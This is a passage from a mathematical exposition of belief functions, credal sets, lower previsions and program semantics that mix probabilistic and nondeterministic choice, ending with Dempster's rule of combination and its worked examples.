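It fails, so no belief function fits. Möbius inversion gives some events negative mass. Every single outcome has lower probability 0, and so mass 0, which means each pair's mass equals its lower probability. That is ½ for the four pairs that fix the result of one coin and 0 for the other two. Each of the four three-outcome events also has lower probability ½, but it contains two pairs with mass ½ each, so its own mass is ½ − ½ − ½ = −½. The set of all four outcomes has mass 1, so the masses still sum to 1.

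Now suppose the first coin is tossed before the adversary picks. After heads, the adversary chooses between HH and HT, and after tails, between TH and TT. This is a belief function with mass ½ on {HH, HT} and ½ on {TH, TT}.

| Event | Lower probability, choice first | Lower probability, toss first |
|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | ½ | ½ |
| Second coin heads | ½ | 0 |
| At least one coin heads | ½ | ½ |
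| Both coins heads | 0 | 0 |
| Coins match | 0 | 0 |

"Second coin heads" is the only event in the table that changes. An adversary who has seen the first coin can order "different" after heads and "same" after tails, so that the second coin always shows tails. An adversary who must choose before the toss can't do this and has only two strategies, "always match" and "always differ". The adversary who sees the toss has both of these, plus "always heads" and "always tails". The credal set of the belief function is a square whose corners are given by these four strategies. The choice-first set is only the diagonal from "always match" to "always differ".

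The 2015 paper *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* describes the toss-first state in terms of ignorance instead of an adversary. X is the result of a fair coin toss, and we know nothing about Y, including how it comes about. The paper defines independence in terms of the masses, so X and Y count as independent. But the credal set includes a distribution in which Y always equals X, because complete ignorance about Y includes the possibility that someone set Y after seeing X. This belief function cannot express the additional knowledge that Y was fixed before the toss.

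### What the adversary knows

McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, calculate the effect of the order for a biased coin. The coin lands heads with probability p, the adversary sets a second coin directly, and the programmer wants the two to match. The method works backwards from a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A chance step takes the average of the values that follow it, and a demonic step takes their minimum. If the toss comes first, the value is

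$$p\cdot\min(1,0)+(1-p)\cdot\min(0,1)=0,$$

because the adversary sees the coin and always makes the other one differ. If the choice comes first, the value is

$$\min\big(p\cdot1+(1-p)\cdot0,\;\;p\cdot0+(1-p)\cdot1\big)=\min(p,\,1-p).$$

Here the adversary can do no better than set the second coin to the side the first is less likely to show, so with p = 0.3 the coins match with probability 0.3. Putting the choice first gives a minimum of averages, whereas a belief function always gives an average of minimums. For a fair coin, *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that an adversary who moves second can make the coins match with any probability from 0 to 1, but if the adversary moves first, the probability is exactly ½.

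The order matters only because it determines whether the choice can depend on the result of the toss. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) studies an "oblivious" adversary, who must write every choice on a tape before the program runs. Against this adversary, "toss, then choose" and "choose, then toss" are equivalent programs. The usual "adaptive" adversary sees each toss as it happens, and a toss followed by a choice gives a belief function only against this second adversary.

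The difference can be large. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a computer keeps one of two memory pages in a fast cache and replaces it at random whenever the adversary requests the other page. An adaptive adversary can force a miss on all n requests, but an oblivious one succeeds with probability only 1/2ⁿ. But even an oblivious adversary can sometimes make a choice depend on a coin toss. Suppose a program reads an extra entry from the tape only when a coin shows 0, and then reads an entry for its final choice. If the tape begins 1, 0, the final choice is 0 when the coin shows 0 and 1 when it shows 1, so it always matches the coin even though the adversary never saw the toss.

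### Convex sets that no belief function matches

The philosopher Henry Kyburg proved in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* that for every belief function there is a closed convex set of probability distributions whose lowest probability for each event equals the belief in that event. The credal set described earlier is such a set. Kyburg also showed that the lowest probabilities of some closed convex sets do not form a belief function, and in the abstract of the published version (1987) he called the theory of belief functions "a proper special case" of convex sets.

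In the counterexample, which Kyburg credits to Teddy Seidenfeld, an open choice also comes before the chance event. Someone either tosses a fair coin twice, or draws a coin from a bag and tosses it twice. In the bag, 40% of the coins have two heads and 60% have two tails. Nobody knows how often the person uses each procedure.

| Event | Fair coin | Coin from the bag | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|
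| First toss heads | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second toss tails | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Either of these | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both of these | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The two-event inequality would require 0.75 to be at least 0.9. Möbius inversion gives each three-outcome event a mass of −0.15.

Kyburg then stated that a convex set's lower probabilities form a belief function whenever they satisfy the two-event inequality. This is a mistake, because Dempster's three-answer example satisfies that inequality but has a negative mass. Black (2013), in *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, uses the example to illustrate the correct condition, total monotonicity.

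Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, give another example of this kind, in which each of four possible answers has a probability between 0.15 and 0.40. Cuzzolin (2021) notes in *Uncertainty measures* that lower probabilities that come from bounds on single answers always satisfy the two-event inequality. In this example, the lower probabilities are 0.15 for a single answer, 0.3 for a pair, 0.6 for a triple and 1 for the full set. Inversion gives mass 0.15 to each single answer, 0 to each pair and 0.15 to each triple. These masses add up to 1.2, so the full set must have mass −0.2.

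Black found that a small change to an experiment can determine whether its lower probabilities form a belief function. If someone tosses one coin twice, and we know only that its chance of heads is at least ½, the lower probabilities are a belief function with mass ¼ on each of {HH}, {HH, HT}, {HH, TH} and {HH, TT}. If someone tosses two different coins, each with its own unknown chance of heads of at least ½, the sets {HH, HT, TT} and {HH, TH, TT} would each need mass −¼. Masses can't be negative, so these lower probabilities are not a belief function. In both experiments, the chance of heads is the open choice, and it is fixed before the tosses. So when an open choice comes before the chance event, the lower probabilities may or may not form a belief function.

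### One belief function, many convex sets

Even when the lower probabilities of a convex set are a belief function, the set may be smaller than the belief function's credal set. Black compares the coin tossed twice with another experiment, in which someone tosses either a fair coin twice or a two-headed coin twice, in an unknown ratio. The two experiments have the same lower probabilities and the same masses, but some bets distinguish them.

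For example, a bet might pay 1 on HT or TH, lose 2 on TT and lose 0.1 on HH. In the second experiment HT, TH and TT are always equally likely, so their payoffs cancel and the loss on HH makes the expected payoff negative. In the first experiment the coin may have a ⅔ chance of heads, and the expected payoff is then about 0.18. Someone who knows only the belief function can't tell whether the bet's expected payoff is certain to be negative.

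The difference is easier to see in an example with three answers, where each of the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} has mass ⅓. Each single answer has belief 0 and each pair has belief ⅓, so the credal set contains every distribution that gives no answer more than ⅔. This set is a hexagon inside the triangle of all distributions on the three answers. Its corners are the six ways of assigning the probabilities ⅔, ⅓ and 0 to a, b and c.

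Now the adversary moves first. The answers form a circle, running from a to b to c and back to a. The adversary picks a starting answer, and chance then either keeps it, with probability ⅔, or moves one step round the circle, with probability ⅓. The three possible starts give the distributions (⅔, ⅓, 0), (0, ⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, 0, ⅔), which are the corners of a smaller triangle inside the hexagon. Each answer still has a lowest probability of 0 and a highest probability of ⅔, so every event has the same lower probability as before.

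Give a, b and c the payoffs 0, 2 and 1.

| Corner (a, b, c) | In the smaller triangle | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (⅔, ⅓, 0) | yes | 2/3 |
| (0, ⅔, ⅓) | yes | 5/3 |
| (⅓, 0, ⅔) | yes | 2/3 |
| (⅔, 0, ⅓) | no | 1/3 |
| (⅓, ⅔, 0) | no | 4/3 |
| (0, ⅓, ⅔) | no | 4/3 |

The worst case is ⅓ for the hexagon and ⅔ for the triangle. The Choquet integral uses only the lower probabilities of events, so it gives ⅓ for both. This is correct for the belief function but too low for the adversary who must choose a starting answer. The integral is never too high, because the belief function's credal set is the largest set with those lower probabilities.

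The mathematician Tobias Fritz explains the loss of information geometrically in a comment on *Imprecise Probabilities* (González-Bravo and López, 2024). With three answers, taking lower and upper probabilities amounts to projecting a convex region onto the sides of the large triangle, and different regions can have the same projections. A payoff such as (0, 2, 1) measures the region in a direction that no event does.

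*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) describes two programs that differ in the same way. In one, a single open choice decides whether the result is red, and if it isn't, a fair coin decides between green and blue. In the other, heads leaves an open choice between red and green, and tails leaves a separate open choice between red and blue. The single choice produces a line segment of distributions, and the separate choices produce a four-cornered region. Both sets have the same lower probabilities as the belief function with mass ½ on {red, green} and ½ on {red, blue}. Only the separate choices allow red after heads and blue after tails. Liell-Cock and Staton distinguish the programs by naming each open choice, so that a choice with a given name has the same result however the coin lands.

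### From probabilities to lower expectations

On a finite set of answers, these examples show that belief functions are among the less general models. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Description of uncertainty | What specifies a state | Example that the row above can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Probability distribution | A number for each answer | |
| Belief function | A non-negative mass for each set | Mass ⅓ on each pair |
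| Lower probability with the two-event inequality | A number for each event | Four answers, each between 0.15 and 0.40 |
| Lower probability of any credal set | A number for each event | "Same" or "different" before the toss |
| Lower expectation | A number for each payoff | The smaller triangle |

A lower expectation carries the same information as its credal set, since the worst-case values of all payoffs determine the set's whole boundary. Cuzzolin also points out that values for events alone can't describe every credal set. The prevision models of mixed choice assign a value to each payoff, so they belong in the last row.

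*Why Do We Need Foundations for Modelling Uncertainties?* (2013) notes that two theories can each be claimed as a special case of the other. Shafer presented ordinary probabilities as a special case of belief functions, while Dempster had already mentioned that lower and upper probabilities might come from a set of ordinary distributions. The two claims are compatible because they concern different rows of the table.

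The scale compares only what each theory can represent. Cuzzolin argues that theories of uncertainty can't all be ranked on a single scale, and groups them by what each was meant to generalise. Denœux (2025), in *Generalised Evidence Theory*, also ranks lower expectations as more general than Dempster-Shafer theory. He instead extends Dempster-Shafer theory by replacing its random sets with random fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree, because this lets him generalise Dempster's rule as well.

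### Is the restriction too tight?

Black objects that belief functions cannot model some simple coin-tossing experiments. A person may reasonably think that each of four candidates has between a 15% and a 40% chance of winning, or that two separate coins both favour heads, but no mass function represents either opinion. Kyburg and Pittarelli conclude that convex sets can represent everything belief functions can, and more.

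Under the restriction, a list of masses determines each belief function and makes its worst-case payoffs easy to compute. A general convex set may have infinitely many corners, as a disc does, and may not be describable by any finite list of weights. Klein (2019), in *Belief functions and Epistemic Random Sets*, defends the expressive power of belief functions by pointing to set-valued data, such as a sensor reading that gives only an interval. The masses are then the probabilities of the possible readings, so the restriction loses no expressive power for such data.

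Despite this simple structure, a mass function can require a very long description. Kyburg notes that n yes-or-no propositions give 2ⁿ possible answers, and a mass function may need a number for each of the 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of answers. Ten propositions give 1,024 answers and more than 10³⁰⁰ sets. The representation saves work only when few sets have positive mass.

Convex sets exclude some reasonable opinions too. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe a die whose manufacturer has either lowered the chance of 1 to 1/12 and raised the chance of 2 to 3/12, or done the reverse. A convex set that contains both possibilities must also contain the fair die, which the information rules out. The nearest belief function puts mass 1/12 on each of {1} and {2} and mass 1/6 on {1, 2}, but it also allows the 1/6 to be split between the two numbers.

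Independence causes a similar problem. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.5, and its tosses are independent. An equal mixture of the distributions for 0.1 and 0.5 makes two tosses dependent. Kyburg and Pittarelli construct a pair of bets that look fair under this mixture but lose money on average for every chance strictly between 0.1 and 0.5. Keeping only lower and upper probabilities also loses independence. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) gives an example with two independent coins, each with a chance of heads between ¼ and ¾. If we keep only the bounds on events, learning the result of one coin widens the range for the other's chance of heads to between ⅛ and ⅞.

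The objection is therefore strongest when a person knows something about how the chance process works, such as that someone fixed a coin's bias before the toss. It is much weaker when the evidence consists of reports that narrow the answer to a set. When no belief function fits exactly, a weaker one can still give safe but possibly loose bounds. For example, in the choice-first coin experiment, the toss-first belief function never overstates a lower probability, but it reduces the lower probability of "second coin heads" from ½ to 0.

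## Why belief functions are not closed under running steps in sequence

A belief function describes a single uncertain result. A program has many steps, and each may depend on the result of the one before, so a general model of mixed choice also needs sequential composition, which feeds the outcome of one uncertain step into the next. Belief functions are not closed under this operation, because running two of them in sequence can put a nondeterministic choice before a chance event, and there may be no mass function that matches the result.

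### Flattening two stages into one

Computer scientists call the structure needed to run steps in sequence a monad, which is a type of uncertain result with two rules. One rule turns a definite answer into an uncertain result that contains no uncertainty. The other takes an uncertain result whose outcomes are themselves uncertain results and flattens these two stages into a single uncertain result over the final answers. Flattening must change nothing when one of the stages is certain. With three stages, it must give the same result whichever neighbouring pair we flatten first. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) point out in *noDice* that a naive mixture of chance and choice breaks this last condition, so a program's meaning can depend on how someone groups its steps.

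Probability distributions form a monad. If a fair coin decides whether to toss a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads or one with a 0.3 chance, flattening the two steps gives a probability of heads of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6. Plain sets also form a monad. An adversary who picks one of the sets {a, b} and {b, c}, then picks a member of it, has the same options as one who picks from {a, b, c}.

Running steps in sequence can fail to give a belief function only when an open choice comes before a toss. A toss followed by an open choice is what a belief function describes, and two open choices in a row merge into one. A toss followed by a belief function that depends on the toss gives a weighted average of belief functions, which is also a belief function.

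Suppose an adversary excludes one of the answers 1, 2 and 3, and a fair coin then decides between the other two. The first step is a vacuous belief function on the three possible exclusions. The second step is an ordinary distribution whatever the adversary excluded, so both steps are belief functions. In the combined result, each single answer has lower probability 0, because the adversary can exclude it. Each pair has lower probability ½, because the adversary can exclude one member but not both. These values match Dempster's three-answer example, where the full set has mass −½, so the result is not a belief function. The same failure occurs in the two-coin experiment, in which the adversary orders "same" or "different" before the toss.

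Goubault-Larrecq notes in the 2007 slides that belief functions model both kinds of choice but do not form a monad, because they have no flattening rule. According to the slides, the same is true of the wider class of set functions that satisfy only the two-event inequality. The two-coin experiment shows why, since its lower probabilities violate that inequality.

Assigning values to payoffs instead of events helps only if we also give up the Choquet integral's additivity for comonotonic payoffs, which are payoffs that never rank two answers in opposite orders. In the earlier example of three answers on a circle, the adversary picks a starting answer, and chance then keeps it or moves one step on. A payoff of 1 on {b, c} and a payoff of 1 on {b} are comonotonic, and their sum pays 0, 2 and 1 for a, b and c. Their worst-case values are ⅓ and 0, but the worst-case value of their sum is ⅔. Goubault-Larrecq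 drops additivity for such payoffs, and the states then form a monad. Some narrower families of belief functions also compose, including one that combines normally distributed noise with completely unknown directions.

### Uniting two mass functions

Another approach is to define an open choice between two mass functions directly. For plain sets, an open choice between two sets is their union. The obvious extension draws a focal set from each mass function independently and takes the union of the two. Applied to a fair coin toss between b and c and a second copy of the same toss, this gives

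$$\left(\tfrac12\{b\}+\tfrac12\{c\}\right)\cup\left(\tfrac12\{b\}+\tfrac12\{c\}\right)=\tfrac14\{b\}+\tfrac12\{b,c\}+\tfrac14\{c\}.$$

The two draws are both b with probability ¼ and both c with probability ¼. With probability ½ they differ, and their union is {b, c}.

A choice between two identical options should make no difference, but here the belief in b falls from ½ to ¼ and its plausibility rises from ½ to ¾. The formula instead describes an adversary who sees the results of two separate coin tosses before picking one. The discrepancy grows with more copies. With n copies, {b} and {c} each have mass 1/2ⁿ and the rest is on {b, c}, so ten copies of a fair toss already give a nearly vacuous belief function.

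We could treat the two sides of the equation as equal by declaring that a choice between identical options changes nothing. Keimel and the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin found that combining these laws makes all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 indistinguishable, as Affeldt, Garrigue and colleagues (2020) report in *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism*. A coin with a 0.7 chance of heads would then be the same as one with a 0.3 chance.

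Replacing sets with bags, which can contain the same member more than once, avoids the contradiction. The bag {b, b} differs from {b}, so the calculation gives ¼{b, b} + ½{b, c} + ¼{c, c}, and a bag with two copies of a toss need not equal one copy. Liell-Cock and Staton note that random bags arise naturally in probabilistic databases, where a query returns many results and the user wants all of them. Bags suit an adversary less well, because offering the same option twice adds nothing.

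### Why no better rule exists

A rule for combining the two mass functions might correlate the draws instead of making them independently. Any such rule must turn a set of distributions (choice, then chance) into a distribution over sets (chance, then choice). A swap that is compatible with both monads is called a distributive law. Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel proved in 2006 that plain sets and finite distributions have no distributive law.

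An argument with four answers shows the problem. An adversary picks one of two fair coins, where the first gives a or b and the second gives c or d. The swap should return a mass function on sets of these answers, subject to three requirements:

- Merging some answers before the swap gives the same result as merging them afterwards.
- If the adversary has only one distribution to pick, the swap keeps its probabilities and puts them on single answers.
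- If every option is a definite answer, the swap returns the set of those answers with mass 1.

We colour a and c red, and b and d blue. If we keep only the colours, both coins give red or blue with probability ½ each, so the adversary has only one distribution to pick. The swap must return ½{red} + ½{blue}, which means no focal set contains both a red answer and a blue one.

If we instead colour a and d red, and b and c blue, the two coins again become identical, so no focal set contains both of these colours. Any two of the four answers have different colours under at least one of the two colourings, so every focal set must have exactly one member.

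Finally, colour a and b red, and c and d blue. The first coin now always gives red and the second always gives blue. By the third requirement, the swap must return {red, blue} with mass 1, but focal sets with one member can't produce a set with two colours, so no swap meets all three requirements. The same argument with chance and choice exchanged rules out a swap in the opposite direction, so plain sets of distributions need a repair too.

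### Convex sets of distributions

The standard fix is to make the nondeterministic choice first and require the set of distributions to be convex, meaning it includes all mixtures of its members. Goubault-Larrecq's *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (2024) credits models of this kind to Michael Mislove, to Regina Tix, Keimel and Plotkin, and to McIver and Morgan.

The set of possible distributions must include all mixtures so that an irrelevant coin toss makes no difference. Suppose a fair coin leads to an open choice between b and c whichever way it lands. The adversary can always pick b, always pick c, or pick b after one result and c after the other. The last strategy gives b and c probability ½ each. Without mixtures, the set would contain these three distributions, although the same choice without the coin gives only two. Including all mixtures gives both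 programs the same set. It doesn't change worst-case values, because an adversary gains nothing by randomising.

In 2020, Alexandre Goy and Daniela Petrişan reached convex sets another way, using a "weak" distributive law. This law turns "chance, then choice" into "choice, then chance" but drops the requirement that a definite set {b, c} become just the two definite answers b and c. The set instead becomes every mixture of them.

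To flatten convex sets, we consider every way the adversary can pick a distribution from the first step's set and then, for each result it allows, a distribution from the second step's set for that result. For each combination of picks, averaging the second distributions, weighted by the first distribution, gives one possible distribution for the whole program. In an example from Gürtler and Kaminski, an adversary sets one coin, a second coin then lands heads with probability ⅔, and the program reports whether they match. If the adversary sets the first coin to heads with probability ¼, the probability of a match is ¼ × ⅔ + ¾ × ⅓ = 5/12. Over all the adversary's options, it ranges from ⅓ to ⅔.

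These models satisfy a law that moves a choice from after a toss to before it. If heads gives x and tails leaves a choice between y and z, the adversary could equally well choose in advance between "x on heads, y on tails" and "x on heads, z on tails", because the decision matters only after tails. Applying this law repeatedly turns any belief function into an open choice among strategies, followed by chance. The opposite law would replace an advance choice between x and a toss of y or z with a toss followed by a choice, between x and y on heads or between x and z on tails. It fails because an adversary who chooses after the toss has more options. If it held, we could move every toss to the front, and every state would be a belief function.

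Laws for programs that combine nondeterministic and probabilistic choice are easy to get wrong. According to Affeldt and colleagues, Jeremy Gibbons and Ralf Hinze proposed a set of these laws in 2011, and other researchers later found that the laws erased the probabilities. Affeldt and colleagues dropped the faulty law and built a convex-set monad in the proof assistant Coq, which checked that the remaining laws hold.

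### Lower previsions

In the prevision models, a state assigns a value to each payoff. A lower prevision is a continuous state with three other properties. Multiplying a payoff by a non-negative number multiplies its value by the same number, raising a payoff never lowers its value, and the value of a sum of payoffs is at least the sum of their values. The lower expectation of a credal set has all three properties.

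We calculate the value of two steps in sequence backwards, as McIver and Morgan do, using the values that the second step gives to a payoff as the payoff for the first step. Suppose the answers 1, 2 and 3 in the exclusion example have payoffs 0, 2 and 6. Excluding 1 leaves an average payoff of 4, excluding 2 leaves 3, and excluding 3 leaves 1, so the value of the program is the smallest of these, 1.

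On a finite set of answers, a lower expectation and its credal set determine each other. *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* extends this correspondence between lower previsions and convex sets to more general spaces, under certain topological conditions. A prevision's set consists of all the distributions whose expected payoffs are never below the prevision's values. The 2024 revision replaces a wrong proof in the 2017 version with a correct proof of a slightly less general lemma. Goubault-Larrecq checked the later papers that might depend on the mistake, and none seemed to be affected.

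Under the conditions given in the slides, every lower prevision with total probability 1 is essentially one open choice followed by one chance event. Goubault-Larrecq calls this "the converse of belief functions". A program may alternate between tosses and choices many times, but its adversary can make a complete plan at the start for what to pick after every sequence of tosses, so the only open choice is which plan to use.

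*Just Previsions* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2026) removes the condition on sums. Each prevision in this larger class is the greatest lower bound of a family of "sublinear" previsions, for which the value of a sum is at most the sum of the values. Sublinear previsions describe angelic choice followed by chance, so we can read a general prevision as a demonic choice by an adversary, then an angelic choice by a helper, then a chance event. Under mild conditions on the space of answers, the demonic and angelic choices can also come in the opposite order. Demonic belief functions are therefore a small part of this class.

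### Keeping more of the history

Varacca's indexed valuations keep plain sets and change how chance is represented instead. An indexed valuation records which random result led to each answer. The valuation for a fair coin that gives b on both sides has two entries, each with probability ½, so it differs from the valuation that gives b with certainty. If a coin leads to the choice {b, c} either way, ordinary probabilities merge the two halves into a single set with probability 1, which erases the record of the toss. Indices keep the halves separate, so the four combinations of picks after heads and tails no longer cause a contradiction.

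The drawback is that tossing a coin and ignoring the result changes a program's meaning. Affeldt and colleagues note that this can be a problem for some applications, and that Varacca and Winskel also gave a construction that uses convex sets and avoids this effect.

A different approach limits the adversary's memory. In the usual models, an adversary remembers every earlier toss, so swapping two assignments may change their effect even if they are to unrelated variables. One model stores the program's state at the most recent open choice, as well as the usual states before and after a step. The modeller can then let a choice depend on some past tosses but not others, instead of on all or none.

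### Naming the choices

For many purposes we would like the order of an independent toss and an open choice not to matter. If a factory fixed a coin's bias years ago, nothing should depend on whether we mention that bias before or after an unrelated toss. But order independence conflicts with other reasonable laws. Write x ⊓ y for an open choice between x and y, and x ⊕ y for a fair toss between them. Then

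$$\begin{aligned}
x\sqcap y&=(x\sqcap y)\oplus(x\sqcap y)\\
&=(x\sqcap y)\oplus(y\sqcap x)\\
&=(x\oplus y)\sqcap(y\oplus x)\\
&=(x\oplus y)\sqcap(x\oplus y)\\
&=x\oplus y.
\end{aligned}$$

In the first and last steps, we assume that a toss or a choice between identical options changes nothing. In the second and fourth, we assume that we can list the two options in either order. In the third, we use order independence to swap the order of the toss and the choices. Together, these assumptions make every open choice equivalent to a fair coin toss.

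Liell-Cock and Staton use this calculation to compare the models by the laws they give up.

| Model | Laws that fail |
|---|---|
| Random bags | Order independence; a choice between identical options changes nothing |
| Indexed valuations | Order independence; a toss between identical options changes nothing |
| Convex sets | Order independence |
| Named choices | None, if swapping two options also flips the name's setting |

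In their own model, every open choice has a name, and a state lists one distribution for each possible setting of the names. The running example needs two names, one for the choice from {a, b} and one for the choice from {b, c, d}, so the state lists 2 × 3 = 6 distributions. These are the corners of the belief function's credal set, and taking all their mixtures recovers the whole set.

The second line of the calculation is not valid when choices have names, because swapping a choice's options means flipping the setting of its name, and we can't flip it only after heads. When two steps run in sequence, the model treats their names as different unless the programmer says otherwise, and the order of the steps then doesn't matter.

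Names also give tighter bounds. In the earlier example with red, green and blue, a single named choice decides whether the result is red, however the coin lands. If the coin comes first, a convex-set model describes the next step with one set for heads (red or green) and another for tails (red or blue), so it loses the connection between them. When the model combines the two steps, the adversary can pick green after heads and red after tails. If red is worth 0, green 10 and blue −10, the expected value then ranges from −5 to 5. With the shared name it is always 0, because the program gives either red for certain or an even chance of green and blue. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composition with names never gives a larger convex set than composition without them, and sometimes gives a smaller one.

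The drawback is that the model distinguishes some programs that have the same convex set. Liell-Cock and Staton show that this extra detail is unavoidable, because merging any of the states would either treat different convex sets as the same or break the rules for composition. Their model covers finite sets of answers, and they leave programs that loop and make an unlimited number of open choices to future work.

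### Two programming languages

Two languages published in 2026 use these models. noDice uses convex sets and has an instruction for an open yes-or-no choice, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. In its main example, a vehicle starts to the left of a runway and can move one place to the right at each step. Its chance of moving is 50% or 75%, depending on its speed, which is an open choice at every step. A sensor gives the correct position 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. After three readings that show the vehicle to the left of the runway, on it and then to the right, noDice calculates that the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is at most about 3.6%.

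The language also lets a program discard runs that contradict an observation, which causes a new problem for composition. Gürtler and Kaminski describe a program that tosses a fair coin. After heads it succeeds with probability 0.75. After tails a helper chooses one of two procedures, each of which first makes an observation that may fail and then has a chance of success. The probabilities of passing the observation and of then succeeding are both 0.5 in the first procedure and both 0.05 in the second. Among the runs after tails that survive the observation, the first procedure is clearly better. But over the whole program the first gives a success probability of ⅔ and the second about 0.72, because the second discards most of the runs after tails, which are less likely to succeed than those after heads. A solver therefore can't find the best choice in each part separately, and noDice has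 to analyse the whole program.

In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) present a language with named choices, embedded in Haskell. The names are part of a program's type, and the compiler rejects any program that joins two parts that use the same name. This prevents accidental links between choices that should be independent. In one example, a robot must move forward twice to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Because the two moves have different names, the language computes the result for four combinations of the extreme values, which gives a probability between 0.36 and 0.81 of reaching the goal.

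Liell-Cock and Staton criticise noDice for losing order independence, which happens because its choices have no names. Whether this is a defect depends on what the open choice represents. The wider bounds in noDice are correct if the choice belongs to an opponent who can watch the tosses and react to them, but they are too wide if it represents a fixed but unknown quantity.

Exact answers can take a long time to compute in the language with names. A program with k yes-or-no choices has 2ᵏ settings to check, and no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Liell-Cock and Staton also provide a faster method that carries an interval through the calculation in a single pass. Its bounds always contain the exact answer, but it doesn't keep track of shared names, so for the program with red, green and blue it returns the range from −5 to 5 instead of 0.

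## Combining independent evidence by Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule merges two reports on the same question. People who use belief functions to weigh evidence need this more often than they need sequential composition. A model of mixed choice can apply the rule if it keeps the focal sets and their masses, but not if it keeps only a set of distributions.

### Intersecting two random sets

Suppose the mass function of the running example, with 0.7 on {a, b} and 0.3 on {b, c, d}, comes from one source. A second source assigns 0.6 to {c, d} and the remaining 0.4 to the full set. For each pair of focal sets, one from each source, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses and assigns the product to their intersection.

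| | {c, d}, mass 0.6 | {a, b, c, d}, mass 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, mass 0.7 | no common answer, 0.42 | {a, b}, 0.28 |
| {b, c, d}, mass 0.3 | {c, d}, 0.18 | {b, c, d}, 0.12 |

The sets {a, b} and {c, d} have no answer in common, so the rule discards their 0.42. The other products add up to 0.58. Dividing each of them by 0.58 gives the combined masses, which are about 0.483 on {a, b}, 0.310 on {c, d} and 0.207 on {b, c, d}. In general, for any non-empty set A,

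$$(m_1\oplus m_2)(A)=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad \kappa=\sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset}m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

*Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (Martin, 2022) calls κ the "degree of conflict". If κ is 1, every pair of focal sets is contradictory and the rule gives no result.

Dempster's rule is ordinary probability applied to pairs of sets instead of single answers. If we draw one focal set from each source independently, the pair (B, C) has probability m₁(B) m₂(C). We then condition on the two sets overlapping, which has probability 1 − κ. The combined mass of A is the conditional probability that the intersection is A. The arithmetic is therefore uncontroversial, but people dispute whether the draws are independent and whether we should discard the conflict.

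Dempster's rule can also be read as a program with mixed choice. The program draws two menus at random and discards any run in which they have nothing in common, and an adversary then picks an answer that appears on both. A language like noDice can express this program. With the earlier payoffs of 1, 4, 2 and 10 for a, b, c and d, the worst-case value is (0.28 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.12 × 2) / 0.58, or about 1.52. This equals the Choquet integral of the payoffs with respect to the combined belief function.

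### Why commonality numbers multiply

The rule is simpler when we describe each source by its commonality numbers. The commonality number of a set A is the total mass of the focal sets that contain all of A:

$$Q(A)=\sum_{B\supseteq A}m(B).$$

In terms of mixed choice, Q(A) is the probability that the adversary's menu includes every answer in A. For a single answer, this probability equals the answer's plausibility.

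An intersection B ∩ C contains all of A exactly when B and C both do. Since the draws are independent, the probability that both sets contain A is the product of the separate probabilities. Conditioning on a non-empty intersection divides this by 1 − κ, so for every non-empty A,

$$Q_{12}(A)=\frac{Q_1(A)\,Q_2(A)}{1-\kappa}.$$

In the example, {c, d} has commonality 0.3 for the first source and 1 for the second. Their product divided by 0.58 is 0.517, which is the sum of the combined masses on {c, d} and {b, c, d}. We recover the masses with a version of Möbius inversion that sums over supersets instead of subsets. The mass of {c, d} is 0.517 − 0.207 = 0.310, because {b, c, d} has commonality 0.207 and the other sets that strictly contain {c, d} have commonality 0.

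Dempster's rule doesn't depend on order or grouping, because multiplication doesn't. We can combine ten sources in any order and rescale once at the end. Kennes (2013), in *Evidential Reasoning in a Categorial Perspective*, identifies the rule without rescaling as a convolution. The distribution of the sum of two independent dice is also a convolution, with addition of numbers in place of intersection of sets.

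Some authors derive the rule from more basic principles. Smets assumes that new evidence can only move the mass on a set to its subsets, and that the order of two pieces of evidence should not matter. The largest family of transfers that meets these assumptions and includes conditioning on an event is exactly the family that Dempster's rule produces, again without rescaling. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) shows that two assumptions about combination are enough to determine the rule, and presents this as a way to make the independence assumption explicit. We can use such derivations to see what we accept in using the rule, but not to check whether two particular witnesses satisfy the assumptions.

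### Combining sources is different from intersecting credal sets

Suppose two sources each assign a mass of 0.5 to {a} and 0.5 to the full set of answers. Three of the four equally likely pairs of focal sets have {a} as their intersection, so Dempster's rule gives {a} a mass of 0.75.

The obvious way to combine two sources with credal sets is to intersect the sets, keeping only the distributions that both sources allow. Here each source allows every distribution that assigns at least 0.5 to a, so the intersection is the same set and the lower probability of a stays at 0.5. Intersection treats the sources as two statements of the same constraint, whereas Dempster's rule treats them as two separate chances of having proof of a.

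Dempster's rule can combine sources that are incompatible when their credal sets are intersected. In the running example, the first source gives {c, d} a probability of at most 0.3 and the second gives it at least 0.6. No distribution meets both conditions, so the intersection is empty. Dempster's rule discards 0.42 of the probability and still gives an answer.

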